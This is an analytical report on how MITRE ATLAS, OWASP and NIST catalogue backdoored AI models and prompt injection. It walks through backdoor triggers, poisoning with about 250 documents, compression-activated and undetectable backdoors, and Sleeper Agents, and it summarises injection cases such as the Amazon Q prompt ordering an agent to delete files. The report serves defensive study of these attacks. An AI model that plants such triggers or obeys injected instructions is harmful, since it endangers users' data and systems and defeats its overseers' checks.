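ATLAS used to have a technique called Backdoor ML Model. In a November 2024 copy of the catalogue, MITRE defined it much as researchers do: the model performs as expected under typical conditions but produces the attacker's desired output when a trigger appears. Its two sub-techniques were Poison ML Model, which covered backdoors planted through training, and Inject Payload, which covered an addition to the model file that detects the trigger and bypasses the model, as in *DeepPayload*.

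MITRE had renamed the technique Manipulate AI Model by June 2025, when Trend Micro described it for Japanese readers. The change probably came in April, since MITRE published an update that month and the new sub-technique Embed Malware has a creation date of 9 April 2025. The definition in MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model*, a page in its separate catalogue of defences, mentions changed weights, changed architecture and hidden malware, but not backdoors or triggers.

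The new scheme is broader. The 2024 wording on poisoned models covered only attackers who interfered with training, so PoisonGPT didn't fit exactly, even though its case study had been in ATLAS for a year. The current wording explicitly includes editing the weights directly. But when MITRE broadened the wording, it dropped the sentence that explained how a model learns to associate a trigger with the attacker's output. Under Poison AI Model, MITRE now describes a change in behaviour that may affect only certain categories or topics, or may make the model worse in general.

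MITRE restored part of the old meaning on 31 July 2026. The main technique now includes models that normally behave as expected and turn malicious only for "selected inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions". On the same day, MITRE revised Training Data Poisoning, which now mentions backdoors activated by specific inputs. ATLAS covered this family of attacks throughout, but for about 15 months its main entry described it less well than in 2024.

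### The case studies

Two of the first 38 ATLAS case studies, PoisonGPT and the one on mobile apps, describe someone planting hidden behaviour in a model. Several others involve poisoning or tampering, and readers can easily mistake them for evidence about backdoors.

| Case study | Type | Date of the attack | Source | Reached ATLAS | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in mobile apps | Exercise | January 2021 | Academic paper, *DeepPayload* | October 2021 | Researchers added a network that responds to a trigger |
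| PoisonGPT | Exercise | July 2023 | Mithril Security | October 2023 | Researchers edited one fact |
| Split-view poisoning | Exercise | February 2023 (first paper) | Academic paper by Carlini and colleagues | Between October 2024 and March 2025 | Researchers showed that they could change the data |
| Organization Confusion on Hugging Face | Exercise | August 2023 | A security researcher, threlfall_hax | April 2025 | A researcher put malware in a model file |
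| Model tampering in exposed registries | Exercise | September 2023 | Trend Micro | April 2025 | Researchers found models that outsiders could change |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face | Incident | Early 2025 | ReversingLabs | April 2025 | Attackers put malware in model files |
| Tay | Incident | March 2016 | Microsoft | October 2020 | Users fed it offensive messages |
| VirusTotal poisoning | Incident | 2020 | McAfee, a security company | June 2021 at the latest | An unknown person submitted misleading malware samples |

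The mobile-app study shows that an academic paper needs evidence from real systems to become an ATLAS case study. Besides testing their attack on their own networks, Li and colleagues examined real apps from Google's store and, according to MITRE, found 54 that were vulnerable, including apps for recognising banknotes, checking faces and handling money. The case study was in ATLAS nine months after the paper was published. The matching sub-technique, Inject Payload, seems to have been added before the case study, since ATLAS had 17 sub-techniques in both June and October 2021.

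None of the real incidents involves a trigger. Attackers who put malware in a model file want to take over the computer that opens it, and the model's answers don't matter to them. In the case that ReversingLabs reported, loading the model gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. The attacker had deliberately damaged the files so that the malware ran before loading failed, which kept Hugging Face's scanner from catching it. Security companies sometimes call this a backdoor too, but it is an ordinary software attack delivered in a model file.

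The maturity levels can therefore mislead. Manipulate AI Model is "realized", which suggests that criminals have used backdoored models, but only one of its four sub-techniques, Embed Malware, has that level. The other three are "demonstrated". Training Data Poisoning is also "realized", but the poisoning incidents among these case studies, Tay and VirusTotal, have no trigger. For backdoors in the strict sense, the accurate level is "demonstrated", which MITRE gives to Insert Backdoor Trigger.

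Incidents did not always reach ATLAS faster than exercises. The malicious files on Hugging Face, an incident, took less than four months, while the PoisonGPT exercise took three and Trend Micro's exercise took 19. These cases are too few to show whether MITRE gives real attacks priority, and one of them, Tay, is older than the catalogue.

### Prompt injection as a comparison

Prompt injection became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that a user could make GPT-3 ignore its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison gave the attack its name that month. OWASP ranked it first in its July 2023 draft, ten months later.

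Backdoors appeared in the same draft as prompt injection, so the adjusted delay is two months for both. But OWASP ranked prompt injection higher and covered it in more detail, giving it its own entry while mentioning backdoors only in examples under Supply Chain.

MITRE did not add a technique called LLM Prompt Injection to ATLAS until October 2023, 13 months after the attack became widely known and seven months after the first case study of it. That case study, which has a creation date of 1 March, describes an attack on MathGPT, a public website that answered maths questions by having GPT-3 write and run code. On 28 January 2023, a user persuaded the model to write code that revealed the site's secret access key.

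MITRE has since described prompt injection in much more detail than backdoors. Prompt injection has three sub-techniques, which cover instructions that the attacker types directly, instructions that the model reads from another source, and instructions that take effect when an event occurs. Separate techniques cover writing the malicious text, disguising it and making it copy itself.

Self-copying prompt injection is the most useful comparison, because it too came from research. In March 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a message that made an AI email assistant repeat the attacker's instructions in its replies, so that they spread to other assistants. Although researchers had shown this only in an experiment, MITRE gave it its own technique, LLM Prompt Self-Replication, by March 2025 at the latest, and labels it "demonstrated". Backdoors activated by compression had been public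 for almost three years when Morris II appeared, and they still don't have their own technique.

### Missing names and missing attacks

Not naming an attack matters little if the broader entry describes it correctly and its advice still works. This is true of clean-label poisoning in ATLAS. MITRE noted in the 2024 text that poisoning may or may not involve changed labels, and the current text covers altered samples as well as altered labels. It is also true of architectural backdoors, since ATLAS has a sub-technique for changes to a model's structure, although it includes no warning that retraining may fail. ATLAS covers web-scale poisoning in unusual detail, including the purchase of expired domains.

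The 250-document result is not a new method, so ATLAS's list of techniques has no gap. But the Training Data Poisoning entry doesn't include the number, because ATLAS has no field for how much an attack costs or how much data it needs. A company that believes its huge training set dilutes any poison will find nothing in the entry to correct that belief.

Compression is a borderline case. The phrase "deployment conditions", which MITRE added in July 2026, is broad enough to include it. But ATLAS's advice on checking models, "Validate AI Model", recommends testing for backdoor triggers and doesn't recommend testing the compressed copy that users will run. A team could follow the advice on the full-size model, find no backdoor, and then activate one by compressing the model.

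The same advice fails for undetectable backdoors, and in this case better wording would not fix it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test of the model's answers will find the trigger, so a defender has to rely on knowing who trained the model and how. ATLAS covers the attack under Poison AI Model but leaves out two important findings, this limit on testing and the main result of *Sleeper Agents*, that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. OWASP did better on the second by linking to the paper ten months after it came out.

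The clearest gap in ATLAS concerns language models. MITRE tags many techniques with the kinds of AI they apply to. Poison AI Model is tagged for predictive, generative and agentic AI, so it covers a poisoned chatbot. Insert Backdoor Trigger, the step in which the attacker activates the backdoor, is tagged only for predictive AI. Its description refers to a "perceptual trigger", which fits a yellow square on a stop sign but not a year in a prompt or a secret phrase in a document, the triggers in *Sleeper Agents* and the 250-document experiment. An analyst who filters ATLAS for generative AI will therefore find the entry for planting such a backdoor but not the one for activating it.

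## Do these processes favour observed and profitable attacks, and why?

Observed attacks are not always profitable, or the reverse, so the two preferences need separate tests. The processes somewhat favour observed attacks, mainly because hidden ones leave few records. But neither MITRE nor OWASP requires an attack to have had a victim, and researchers or red teams carried out 50 of the 68 attacks in ATLAS's case studies. The evidence that the processes favour profitable attacks is weaker. Only about eight of the case studies describe attackers who wanted money or a commercial advantage.

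### From an attack to a record

A real attack has to pass through five stages before it can count as evidence in a catalogue:

1. Somebody attempts it.
2. The victim, or someone else, detects that something is wrong.
3. An investigator traces the problem to its cause.
4. Someone who knows the cause discloses it.
5. An editor or a classifier recognises what kind of attack it was.

Attacks on applications are often easy to detect. Tay's offensive tweets were public from the start, and a company whose cloud account is running someone else's jobs will eventually notice the charges. A backdoor is harder to notice because, even when somebody activates it, the result may look like an ordinary mistake. If a coding assistant adds a security flaw whenever the prompt contains a certain year, a developer who finds the flaw will probably fix the code without suspecting a backdoor.

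Tracing the cause can take a lot of work even when the evidence is visible. In the VirusTotal case, as MITRE describes it, McAfee's researchers noticed an unusual number of reports of one ransomware family. They compared the samples and found that all had the same compile time and that 74% to 98% of their code matched. Somebody had used a tool called metame to turn one file into many variants. Some variants would not run, but security companies had started to classify them as the same ransomware. McAfee never identified the person responsible. An investigator with a backdoored model usually has less evidence, because the weights don't show what the trigger is.

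Disclosure depends on whether the victim has anything to gain from it. A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model can delete the file and say nothing. Some disclosed cases then drop out at the last stage. In OWASP's incident corpus, 14% of the records dropped out because they lacked enough detail to sort.

### A worked example with invented figures

The expected number of records, R, is the number of attacks, N, multiplied by the share that gets through each stage:

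R = N × p<sub>detected</sub> × p<sub>traced</sub> × p<sub>disclosed</sub> × p<sub>classified</sub>

The figures below are invented, except for the 86% that OWASP's classifiers could sort. To keep the example short, I assume that everyone who detects an attack also finds its cause.

| | Attacks on applications | Backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 100 | 100 |
| Detected | 80 (80%) | 5 (5%) |
| Disclosed | 40 (50% of those detected) | 1 (20% of those detected) |
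| Classified | about 34 (86% of those disclosed) | about 1 (86% of those disclosed) |

In this example, the two kinds of attack are equally common, but backdoors would look 40 times rarer to someone who saw only the records. Differences in detection account for a factor of 16, and differences in disclosure for a factor of 2.5.

The database could easily contain no backdoors at all. Each one has a chance of 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.86 = 0.0086 of ending up as a record, so the chance that all 100 leave no trace is

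(1 − 0.0086)<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.42

At these rates, an empty database would rule out, with 95% confidence, only totals above about 350 backdoors.

None of this shows that hidden backdoors are likely, because the database would be just as empty if nobody had ever planted one. The result also depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. If the rate were 40% instead of 5%, the same 100 backdoors would lead to about seven records.

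### Why a backdoored model often fits no vulnerability record

Part of OWASP's corpus came from public vulnerability databases, which were designed for ordinary software. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) explained in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program can get it a CVE number and a severity score out of ten. They listed the tracking and scoring of ML vulnerabilities among the gaps that researchers still had to fill.

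A CVE normally describes a mistake in a named product, which the maker can correct in a later version. A backdoored model may contain no mistake, because the file does what its maker intended, and the program that loads it may also be working correctly. The person who uploaded the model may be anonymous, and other people may have renamed, compressed or fine-tuned their own copies, leaving no single version to repair.

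A record is easier to create when a company is responsible for the product. In July 2025, someone inserted a malicious prompt into the Amazon Q extension for a code editor, instructing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A syntax error kept the code from running, but the case still has a CVE number. If someone tampered with a model that Amazon itself published, the company could probably report it the same way.

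Companies also disagree about where their responsibility ends. Lumia Security showed that an attacker could take login tokens from the memory of the Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot desktop applications and impersonate the user. According to MITRE, Microsoft replied that the attack did not bypass a security boundary and so did not qualify for a CVE. When Pillar Security hid instructions in the files that configure AI coding assistants, the makers of Cursor, one of the assistants, considered the risk the users' responsibility. A company that runs a model-hosting website could give a similar answer to someone who chose to download a backdoored model.

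MITRE accepted both demonstrations as case studies despite these replies. ATLAS therefore depends less on vulnerability records than OWASP's incident data does. OWASP's other source, a database of harms caused by AI, would include a backdoor only if it had hurt someone and an investigator had traced the harm to the backdoor.

### Exercises skip most of the stages

Researchers who carry out an attack already know that it happened and what caused it, and they usually want to publish it, so the only remaining step is to classify it. This helps explain why exercises make up 74% of ATLAS's case studies.

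Backdoors have benefited from this, since all the case studies in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model are exercises. In the newest, which MITRE added on 31 July 2026, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe put a backdoor in the message template and tested it on eighteen models from seven families. When the trigger appeared, the template could make an agent misuse its tools, leak data or put the attacker's code into a program. The case study cites Pillar's original demonstration and the later paper by Fogel and colleagues. Fujitsu also takes part in MITRE's Secure AI project, which may have helped the work get noticed.

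The examples of prompt injection come even more heavily from exercises. MITRE names it in the descriptions of at least 20 of the 50 exercises. Only two of the 18 incidents involve planted instructions meant to misdirect an AI system, and neither attack seems to have worked. One is the Amazon Q case, and the other is prototype malware containing text that instructed AI security tools to report "no malware detected". Check Point, the security company that found the malware, tried the text on several models without success.

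Prompt injection has a large place in ATLAS, probably because researchers can demonstrate it with little effort on products that many people use. They need only a chatbot account and a web page or an email. If MITRE mainly favoured attacks that criminals had used successfully, prompt injection would have a much smaller place. To demonstrate a backdoor on the same chatbot, researchers would have to get a tampered model past the company that runs it, or poison data that the company will later use for training. Backdoor researchers usually work on open models on their own computers instead, and MITRE's reviewers may find those results less striking.

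Who does the research also matters. *Module 1* (Pennington, 2020), part of a MITRE course on turning written reports into ATT&CK entries, teaches analysts to hedge against bias in themselves and their sources. The same caution applies to ATLAS, because security companies carried out just over half of its exercises, and a company that sells protection for chatbots has a commercial reason to study chatbots.

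Whether an attack has been observed matters more once it is on the list, because ATLAS has a "realized" level and OWASP gives incident data a quarter of the weight. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec project, told ReversingLabs that the vote shows what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. The two are not fully separate, because incidents that practitioners have heard about also influence what they worry about.

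### The motives behind the incidents

MITRE's case study data has fields for the type of case, the attacker, the target, the date and, for incidents, who reported it. It has no field for motive. The descriptions allow a rough division of the 18 incidents:

| Apparent motive | Incidents | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Money or commercial advantage | 8 | Tax fraud with faked faces, benefit fraud, hijacked Ray machines, stolen access to language models, phishing, a deepfake tool for sale, copying of Claude's abilities, a service for getting around safety filters |
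| Espionage | 2 | SesameOp and LAMEHUG, both malicious software that used AI services |
| Vandalism or sabotage | 2 | Tay, Amazon Q |
| Security research | 1 | Clearview AI |
| Unclear | 5 | VirusTotal, a poisoned PyTorch package, malware in models on Hugging Face, the malware prototype, a tool that copied users' emails to an attacker |

Some of the eight were profitable. One man wore wigs in selfies to match fake driving licences, filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, and received at least $3.4 million. Other criminals used stolen passwords to run language models at their victims' expense. The security company Sysdig estimated that this could cost up to $46,000 a day for a single model.

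Two of the eight are debatable. In one, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on Claude's answers. The alleged motive is commercial, but this is not an ordinary crime for money. In the other, a group called Storm-2139 supplied tools that let people make sexual images with Microsoft's AI service. MITRE does not mention what the group earned.

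Money is the most common known motive, but it accounts for only 12% of all the case studies. The figure of eight in 18 could reflect either MITRE's preferences or those of attackers. If most people who attack AI systems want money, a neutral catalogue would mostly contain attacks for money. Finding a bias would require knowing which incidents MITRE turned down and what those attackers wanted.

If MITRE gave profitable attacks priority, they should appear in ATLAS quickly, but these cases show no sign of that. Going by the dates in MITRE's data, which contain errors, the phishing case took 33 months from the attack to its entry in ATLAS, Storm-2139 took 18, the deepfake tool 13 and the stolen access to language models 11. The copying of Claude took one month, and PoisonGPT, which made no money, took three.

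### What attackers choose when they want money

The lists could still favour profitable attacks without MITRE or OWASP deciding that they should. Criminals would choose the attacks that make money, some victims would report them, and those reports would raise a technique's maturity level in ATLAS or add to OWASP's incident count.

An attacker who wants money will compare the expected profit of each method:

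expected profit = sB − C

where s is the chance of success, B the payoff and C the cost. A clever new method has no advantage unless it improves one of these numbers. If a crude method works often enough, it wins because it costs less.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about attacks that fool a finished model. Academic researchers often compute a gradient, which shows how to change each part of an input to mislead the model most efficiently. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose team included people from Meta and Norton, argue that actual attackers use much simpler tactics.

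The phishing case in ATLAS comes from "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". A security company used several image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. The company found in its logs that attackers had edited the logos of well-known brands by hand, without computing gradients, to avoid recognition. The edited logos got past the classifier that looked for imitated brands, but other parts of the system still caught the pages.

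*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection software. It explains that outsiders normally can't see a deployed model's gradients or send it test queries. They can more easily make small changes to their traffic, which requires no knowledge of the model. The paper also repeats, without investigating it again, a finding by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Like all such evidence, this finding is limited because defenders do not notice successful evasions.

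These papers are about evasion, so they apply to backdoors only by imperfect analogy. Planting a backdoor can take little money or few documents, as the $60 estimate for poisoning web datasets and the 250-document experiment showed. Profiting from it is harder, because a victim has to train on the poisoned data or download the model, then use it for something worth attacking, and the attacker has to get the trigger in front of it. If each of these three conditions had a one-in-ten chance of being met, to take another invented figure, the attack would succeed once in a thousand attempts. By contrast, malware hidden in a model file only requires somebody to open the file.

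An intelligence agency might calculate differently, because it can wait years for results, does not need to make money, and has a strong reason to stay hidden. Investigators uncovered both espionage cases in ATLAS by finding malicious software, not by examining a model's weights. The attackers with the best reasons to use backdoors may therefore be the least likely to leave a record. If so, the catalogue would contain mostly profitable incidents even if its editors did not consider profit when selecting them.

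### What practitioners worry about

OWASP gives most weight to practitioners' opinions, so it matters where those opinions come from. In the best-known survey, which Microsoft quoted when it launched the ML matrix in 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed a model developer and someone in charge of security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations were large, and ten were cybersecurity companies or agencies. None were startups, and most were from the United States and Europe.

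The interviewers went through a list of eleven attacks and asked which would affect the organisation most.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Stealing a model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private training data from a model | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Altering inputs to fool a model | 2 |
| ML supply chain, and four others | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, although there were 28 organisations and each could choose only one attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't explain the extra answer, but it makes little difference to the order.

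Backdoors did fairly well in the survey, where respondents chose them twice as often as altered inputs. Nobody chose an attack on the supply chain, although the survey cited the same paper as an example of both that attack and a backdoored model. Respondents were evidently influenced partly by the names. The same may be true of OWASP's 2024 ballot, so its results may not show how dangerous voters thought backdoors were.

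Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested that poisoning came first because so many people remembered Tay. A financial technology company named Tay when explaining its fears about bad recommendations. If this explanation is right, one very public incident influenced what practitioners feared four years later. Observed attacks could gain an advantage in OWASP's vote in the same way, even without incident data.

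People can also be unconcerned about an attack because they don't know about it. Only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on ML, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Kathrin Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about the attacks they had encountered and the ones they feared, and found that prior knowledge of ML security affected how they saw the threats. The 2024 vote might therefore have gone differently if more backdoor specialists had taken part.

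Academic researchers can misjudge the danger too. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about how they used AI and compared their answers with six widely studied kinds of attack. All six could apply in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that would be hard to get in a real company. So practitioners may sometimes have good reason to rank an academic attack low.

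Recent surveys don't seem to repeat the question from 2020, so we can't directly see how the order has changed. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) examines related questions, including whether people's concern depends on their background and whether time and money affect the precautions they take. It also cites Boenisch and colleagues' interviews with 72 participants, who tended to put working features ahead of security and had little awareness of the threats. OWASP's votes are the best available sign of recent opinion, and they suggest that prompt injection has replaced poisoning as the main worry.

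### Other explanations for the delay

Researchers may not be sending their work to MITRE. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues asked anyone who published a new attack on ML to register it in MITRE's framework so that security analysts could find it. Few seem to have done so. About seven of ATLAS's 50 exercises credit the people behind an academic paper. Universities generally reward publications, not catalogue entries. The phishing paper, for example, was public by early 2023, but MITRE listed the case only in September 2025, and it appears to be the only user-submitted case study in that release.

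MITRE's submission records could settle what caused the delay. It would be largely due to researchers if MITRE received few proposals about backdoors and accepted them as often as others, but due to the admission threshold if MITRE received many and refused most of them. Researchers could also run a small test by submitting a demonstration of a compression backdoor in a popular open model and publishing MITRE's reply.

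Lack of time is another possible explanation. MITRE's catalogue team appears small from the outside, and OWASP relies on volunteers. Overwork should delay the listing of all kinds of attack by similar amounts, and EchoLeak provides some evidence of this. In that attack, a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data without the user opening it. MITRE dates this prompt injection to May 2025 and added it in June 2026, a delay about as long as the one for the message-template backdoor.

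But a shortage of time can't easily explain why backdoors activated by compression have no entry of their own after more than five years. MITRE added over 50 case studies in that period. If time was the main obstacle, the simpler submission forms and monthly releases that MITRE has since introduced should shorten the wait for both backdoors and prompt injection. If the wait shortens only for prompt injection, something else is delaying backdoors.

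The intended readership explains OWASP's choice of attacks better than it explains ATLAS's. Many people who build LLM applications never train a model. Even in 2020, ten of the 28 organisations in the Microsoft survey rented ML as a service, and only two built their systems from scratch. One respondent expected the service provider to supply secure algorithms. A customer of such a service can limit what a chatbot is allowed to do but cannot inspect its training data.

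But OWASP's list is also for data scientists, many of whom train or fine-tune models. Developers who download a model without training it also need to know about backdoors. OWASP could test how much its audience affects the ranking by asking voters about their jobs. If people who train models ranked backdoors much higher than people who only use them, the mix of voters would explain much of the low ranking of backdoors.

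OWASP's limit of ten entries is another reason to combine backdoors with poisoning. The October 2024 vote counts would show whether Backdoor Attacks narrowly missed the list or had little support. OWASP could also ask voters to choose twenty risks instead of ten. If backdoors easily made the longer list, space was probably the obstacle. If voters still preferred to leave them under poisoning, they must have thought a separate entry unnecessary. ATLAS has no limit on entries but also groups many variants under one technique, so limited space cannot be the only reason for broad entries.

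### The case for a high threshold

There is a good argument for keeping some backdoor research out, because most security teams have too little time to read every extra entry. Listing every published variant would make a catalogue tiring to search, and a team could spend weeks preparing for attacks that work only under unusual conditions. Most readers would probably get more protection from a short description of the whole family of attacks than from forty entries that differ in one detail.

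The argument is weaker when the threshold depends on observed use. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that risk depends on both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do. Past incidents are evidence about likelihood, though poor evidence for attacks that are hard to detect. They are little guide to the damage from an attack that nobody has yet carried out. A backdoor in a model that thousands of companies use could be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely.

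MITRE partly avoids the problem by including attacks known only from research and letting readers filter them out, which keeps the catalogue usable without hiding those attacks from everyone. OWASP can't do the same with only ten places, but it can add to existing entries. For example, it could add a sentence advising readers to test the compressed copy of a model as well as the original, without removing another risk from the list.

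## How do other catalogues treat attacks known only from research?

NIST, the US standards agency, describes backdoors that nobody has seen in use, and so does the OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide to AI security. The AI Incident Database includes only events in which somebody alleges a harm or a near miss. OWASP's list for web applications falls in between, because it fills eight of its ten places from test data and the other two from a survey. Even catalogues that accept research can be slow to add it, and NIST took up to 47 months to mention backdoors that activate when someone compresses a model.

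### NIST's taxonomy of the research literature

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is based on a literature review, conversations with experts and the authors' own research. An attack can be included even if it has had no victims. The authors wanted to cover the "most widely studied and currently effective attacks", so they may still leave out a paper that nobody has followed up. They don't claim that the taxonomy is complete, and they counted more than 11,354 papers on the subject published between 2021 and July 2024.

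They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. They place backdoor poisoning among attacks on integrity, which make a model give the answers an attacker wants. They say backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. In the stop-sign example, the attacker had to alter the training images and then stick a yellow square on a real sign.

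NIST gives backdoor poisoning one code and clean-label backdoors another. Model poisoning has separate codes, including one for models that a supplier has tampered with. The other variants appear only in the text:

- latent backdoors, which survive when a user retrains the last few layers on clean data
- triggers that change position from one image to the next
- triggers that spread across the whole image or change with the input
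- triggers that look like natural reflections
- physical triggers, such as sunglasses or earrings that fool facial recognition
- architectural backdoors, which are in the network's structure.

NIST's codes are about as broad as the techniques in ATLAS. NIST's advantage is that the text beneath the codes briefly explains each variant and cites the papers, whereas the main backdoor entries in ATLAS have no references.

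Vassilev and colleagues also describe the weaknesses of the defences. For example, tools that try to reconstruct the trigger generally assume that it is a fixed pattern. Researchers designed most defences for image classifiers, and some failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry contains no comparable discussion.

The 2025 edition mentions three results that ATLAS had not specifically covered by July 2026:

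| Result | First public | Delay before NIST's 2025 edition | Delay in ATLAS by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor activated by compression | April 2021 | 47 months | 63+ months |
| Undetectable backdoor | April 2022 | 35 months | 51+ months |
| Backdoor that survives safety training | January 2024 | 14 months | 30+ months |

NIST's delays are upper limits, because an earlier edition may have mentioned some of these results. NIST gives none of the three results its own code, and two of them, compression and undetectability, appear in a closing chapter on unsolved problems.

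Vassilev and colleagues call undetectable backdoors "information-theoretically undetectable", which is too strong. That term would mean that even a tester with unlimited computing power could not find them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved only that no efficient test could find them, and their proof depends on cryptographic assumptions.

NIST includes all this research even though it considers poisoning hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. It gives three real cases of poisoning: the Tay chatbot, the misleading malware samples on VirusTotal, and attackers who sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. It doesn't mention triggers in any of them. If NIST had required a real incident, it would have had to omit almost all of its section on backdoors.

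NIST rarely publishes new editions of its taxonomy. It published a first draft in March 2023, the finished version in 2024 and the current edition in March 2025. In early December 2026, NIST's page for the taxonomy showed no newer edition. The page also has a June 2025 note about an error in the index of attacks, which NIST plans to correct in a future update.

The current edition is therefore too old to include the message-template backdoor of July 2025, which ATLAS added a year after its publication. It also predates the finding that about 250 documents can be enough to poison a language model, so it still describes the amount of poison needed as a small share of the dataset. Keeping the taxonomy current is a lot of work, since the main text is 60 pages long and the references take up another 46.

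### Two survey places on OWASP's web list

OWASP's list for web applications starts from test results. For the 2025 edition, companies reported how many applications they had tested and how many contained each type of weakness. The measured prevalence of a weakness is

P = a/n

where n is the number of applications tested and a is the number with at least one instance. An application with 4,000 instances counts the same as an application with four. If no tool can find a weakness, a is zero however common the weakness is.

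OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains that the editors don't rely on these figures alone because "examining the contributed data is essentially looking into the past." Researchers must first discover a weakness and work out how to test for it. Toolmakers must then automate the test and run it on many applications, which can take years. The editors therefore choose eight categories from the data and two more from a survey of practitioners.

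The survey helped Software Supply Chain Failures reach third place on the list, although the category had the fewest occurrences in the data. Respondents voted overwhelmingly for it. OWASP says the count is low because these failures are hard to test for. That explanation is plausible, but the low count can't confirm it, and the same is true of the "defense effect" for prompt injection. The recorded flaws in this category had the highest average scores for ease of exploitation and for impact, which is some separate evidence that the risk is serious.

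Like this category, backdoored models are hard to test for and often reach the victim through a supplier. But the survey fills only two places, and a weakness can still wait a long time to be listed. Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, told SecurityBrief UK that Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions had been just outside the Top 10 for several years. It made the 2025 list once it had enough data and support in the survey.

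OWASP's LLM list reverses this balance by giving the vote more weight than the incident data. Under the web list's rule, prompt injection would have needed one of the two survey places in 2026, because it was outside the top ten on incidents. Backdoors would have had to compete with every other poorly recorded risk for the remaining place. Attacks without incidents therefore have a better chance of inclusion under the LLM list's rule, provided that voters care about them.

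The web rule also needs much better data than the LLM project has. It depends on companies testing very large numbers of applications. The editors also spent several months sorting 589 types of weakness, and wrote that they could have continued for months more.

### The AI Exchange and the Machine Learning Security Top 10

OWASP's AI Exchange aims to be comprehensive, while a Top 10 is meant to raise awareness. Rob van der Veer founded the Exchange in 2022. According to its *AI Security Overview*, more than 170 selected experts write and continuously update the text. Anyone else can propose a change through GitHub, suggest an idea or apply to become an author. The contribution guidelines cover advertising, conflicts of interest and the use of AI, but set no minimum evidence for an attack. A researcher could therefore propose adding a backdoor attack based on a single paper, and the editors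 would decide whether to include it.

Some of the Exchange's contributors also work on OWASP's ranked lists. They include Rock Lambros, who co-led the 2026 LLM list, and John Sotiropoulos, who chaired the agentic list. A different group of experts is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the Exchange covers backdoors more fully.

OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* divides data poisoning into sabotage, which affects ordinary inputs, and targeted poisoning, which it also calls a "Trojan attack" or "backdoor". In its example, an attacker who wants a missile's camera system to mistake certain houses for fighter planes adds pictures of houses with white crosses on their doors to the training data, labelled as planes. A normal test set has no such houses, so testing would not reveal the backdoor. The reading list includes *BadNets*, Turner and colleagues' clean-label paper, and a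 summary of 15 backdoor papers from a 2023 computer vision conference.

The page also gives more practical advice than OWASP's LLM list. One method, called selective amnesia, has two steps:

1. The defender retrains the model on clean data with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor.
2. The defender retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled data, so that it learns the normal task again.

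The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, and may need only 0.1% as much data as was in the original training set. The page's claim about speed comes from an experiment with handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a large language model.

Recent research casts doubt on two other pieces of advice. The first is to add clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but the 250-document result suggests that this may not be enough. The second is to remove backdoors by pruning, which means deleting parts of the network that the model doesn't need for its normal task. Pruning is also a way to compress a model, so it could activate a backdoor designed to appear after compression. Continuous editing means such advice can be corrected at any time, but somebody still has to notice the problem.

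This coverage also makes the document much longer. The Exchange has grown to 383 pages, so it includes a threat-modelling guide and a chatbot to help readers find the parts that apply to them. The Exchange acknowledges that keeping such a large text consistent is much harder than letting everyone publish separately.

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 is shorter and appears much less active. OWASP describes it as a peer-reviewed overview of the main security problems in machine learning, and invites contributions through a project wiki. In July 2026, OWASP's project page still described the list as a draft under frequent modification. But FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, labels the entries 2023 on its page *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, and the AI Exchange still links to a 2023 entry.

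Ecosyste.ms' *OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 Project* listed 49 open issues in the code repository, though that count may be out of date. The list appears to have had no new edition since 2023, but that doesn't necessarily mean OWASP has abandoned it.

The project's overview doesn't mention backdoors. The closest entries on the FINOS page are Data Poisoning Attack, ML Supply Chain Attacks and Transfer Learning Attack. A backdoor could fit under any of these, depending on how the attacker planted it.

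### Databases that wait for an event

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI so that people can avoid repeating it. Its founders took inspiration from the CVE system for software flaws. By September 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Human editors decide what to include.

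*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Editors therefore record publicly documented allegations without requiring proof that the harm occurred or trying to settle every factual dispute.

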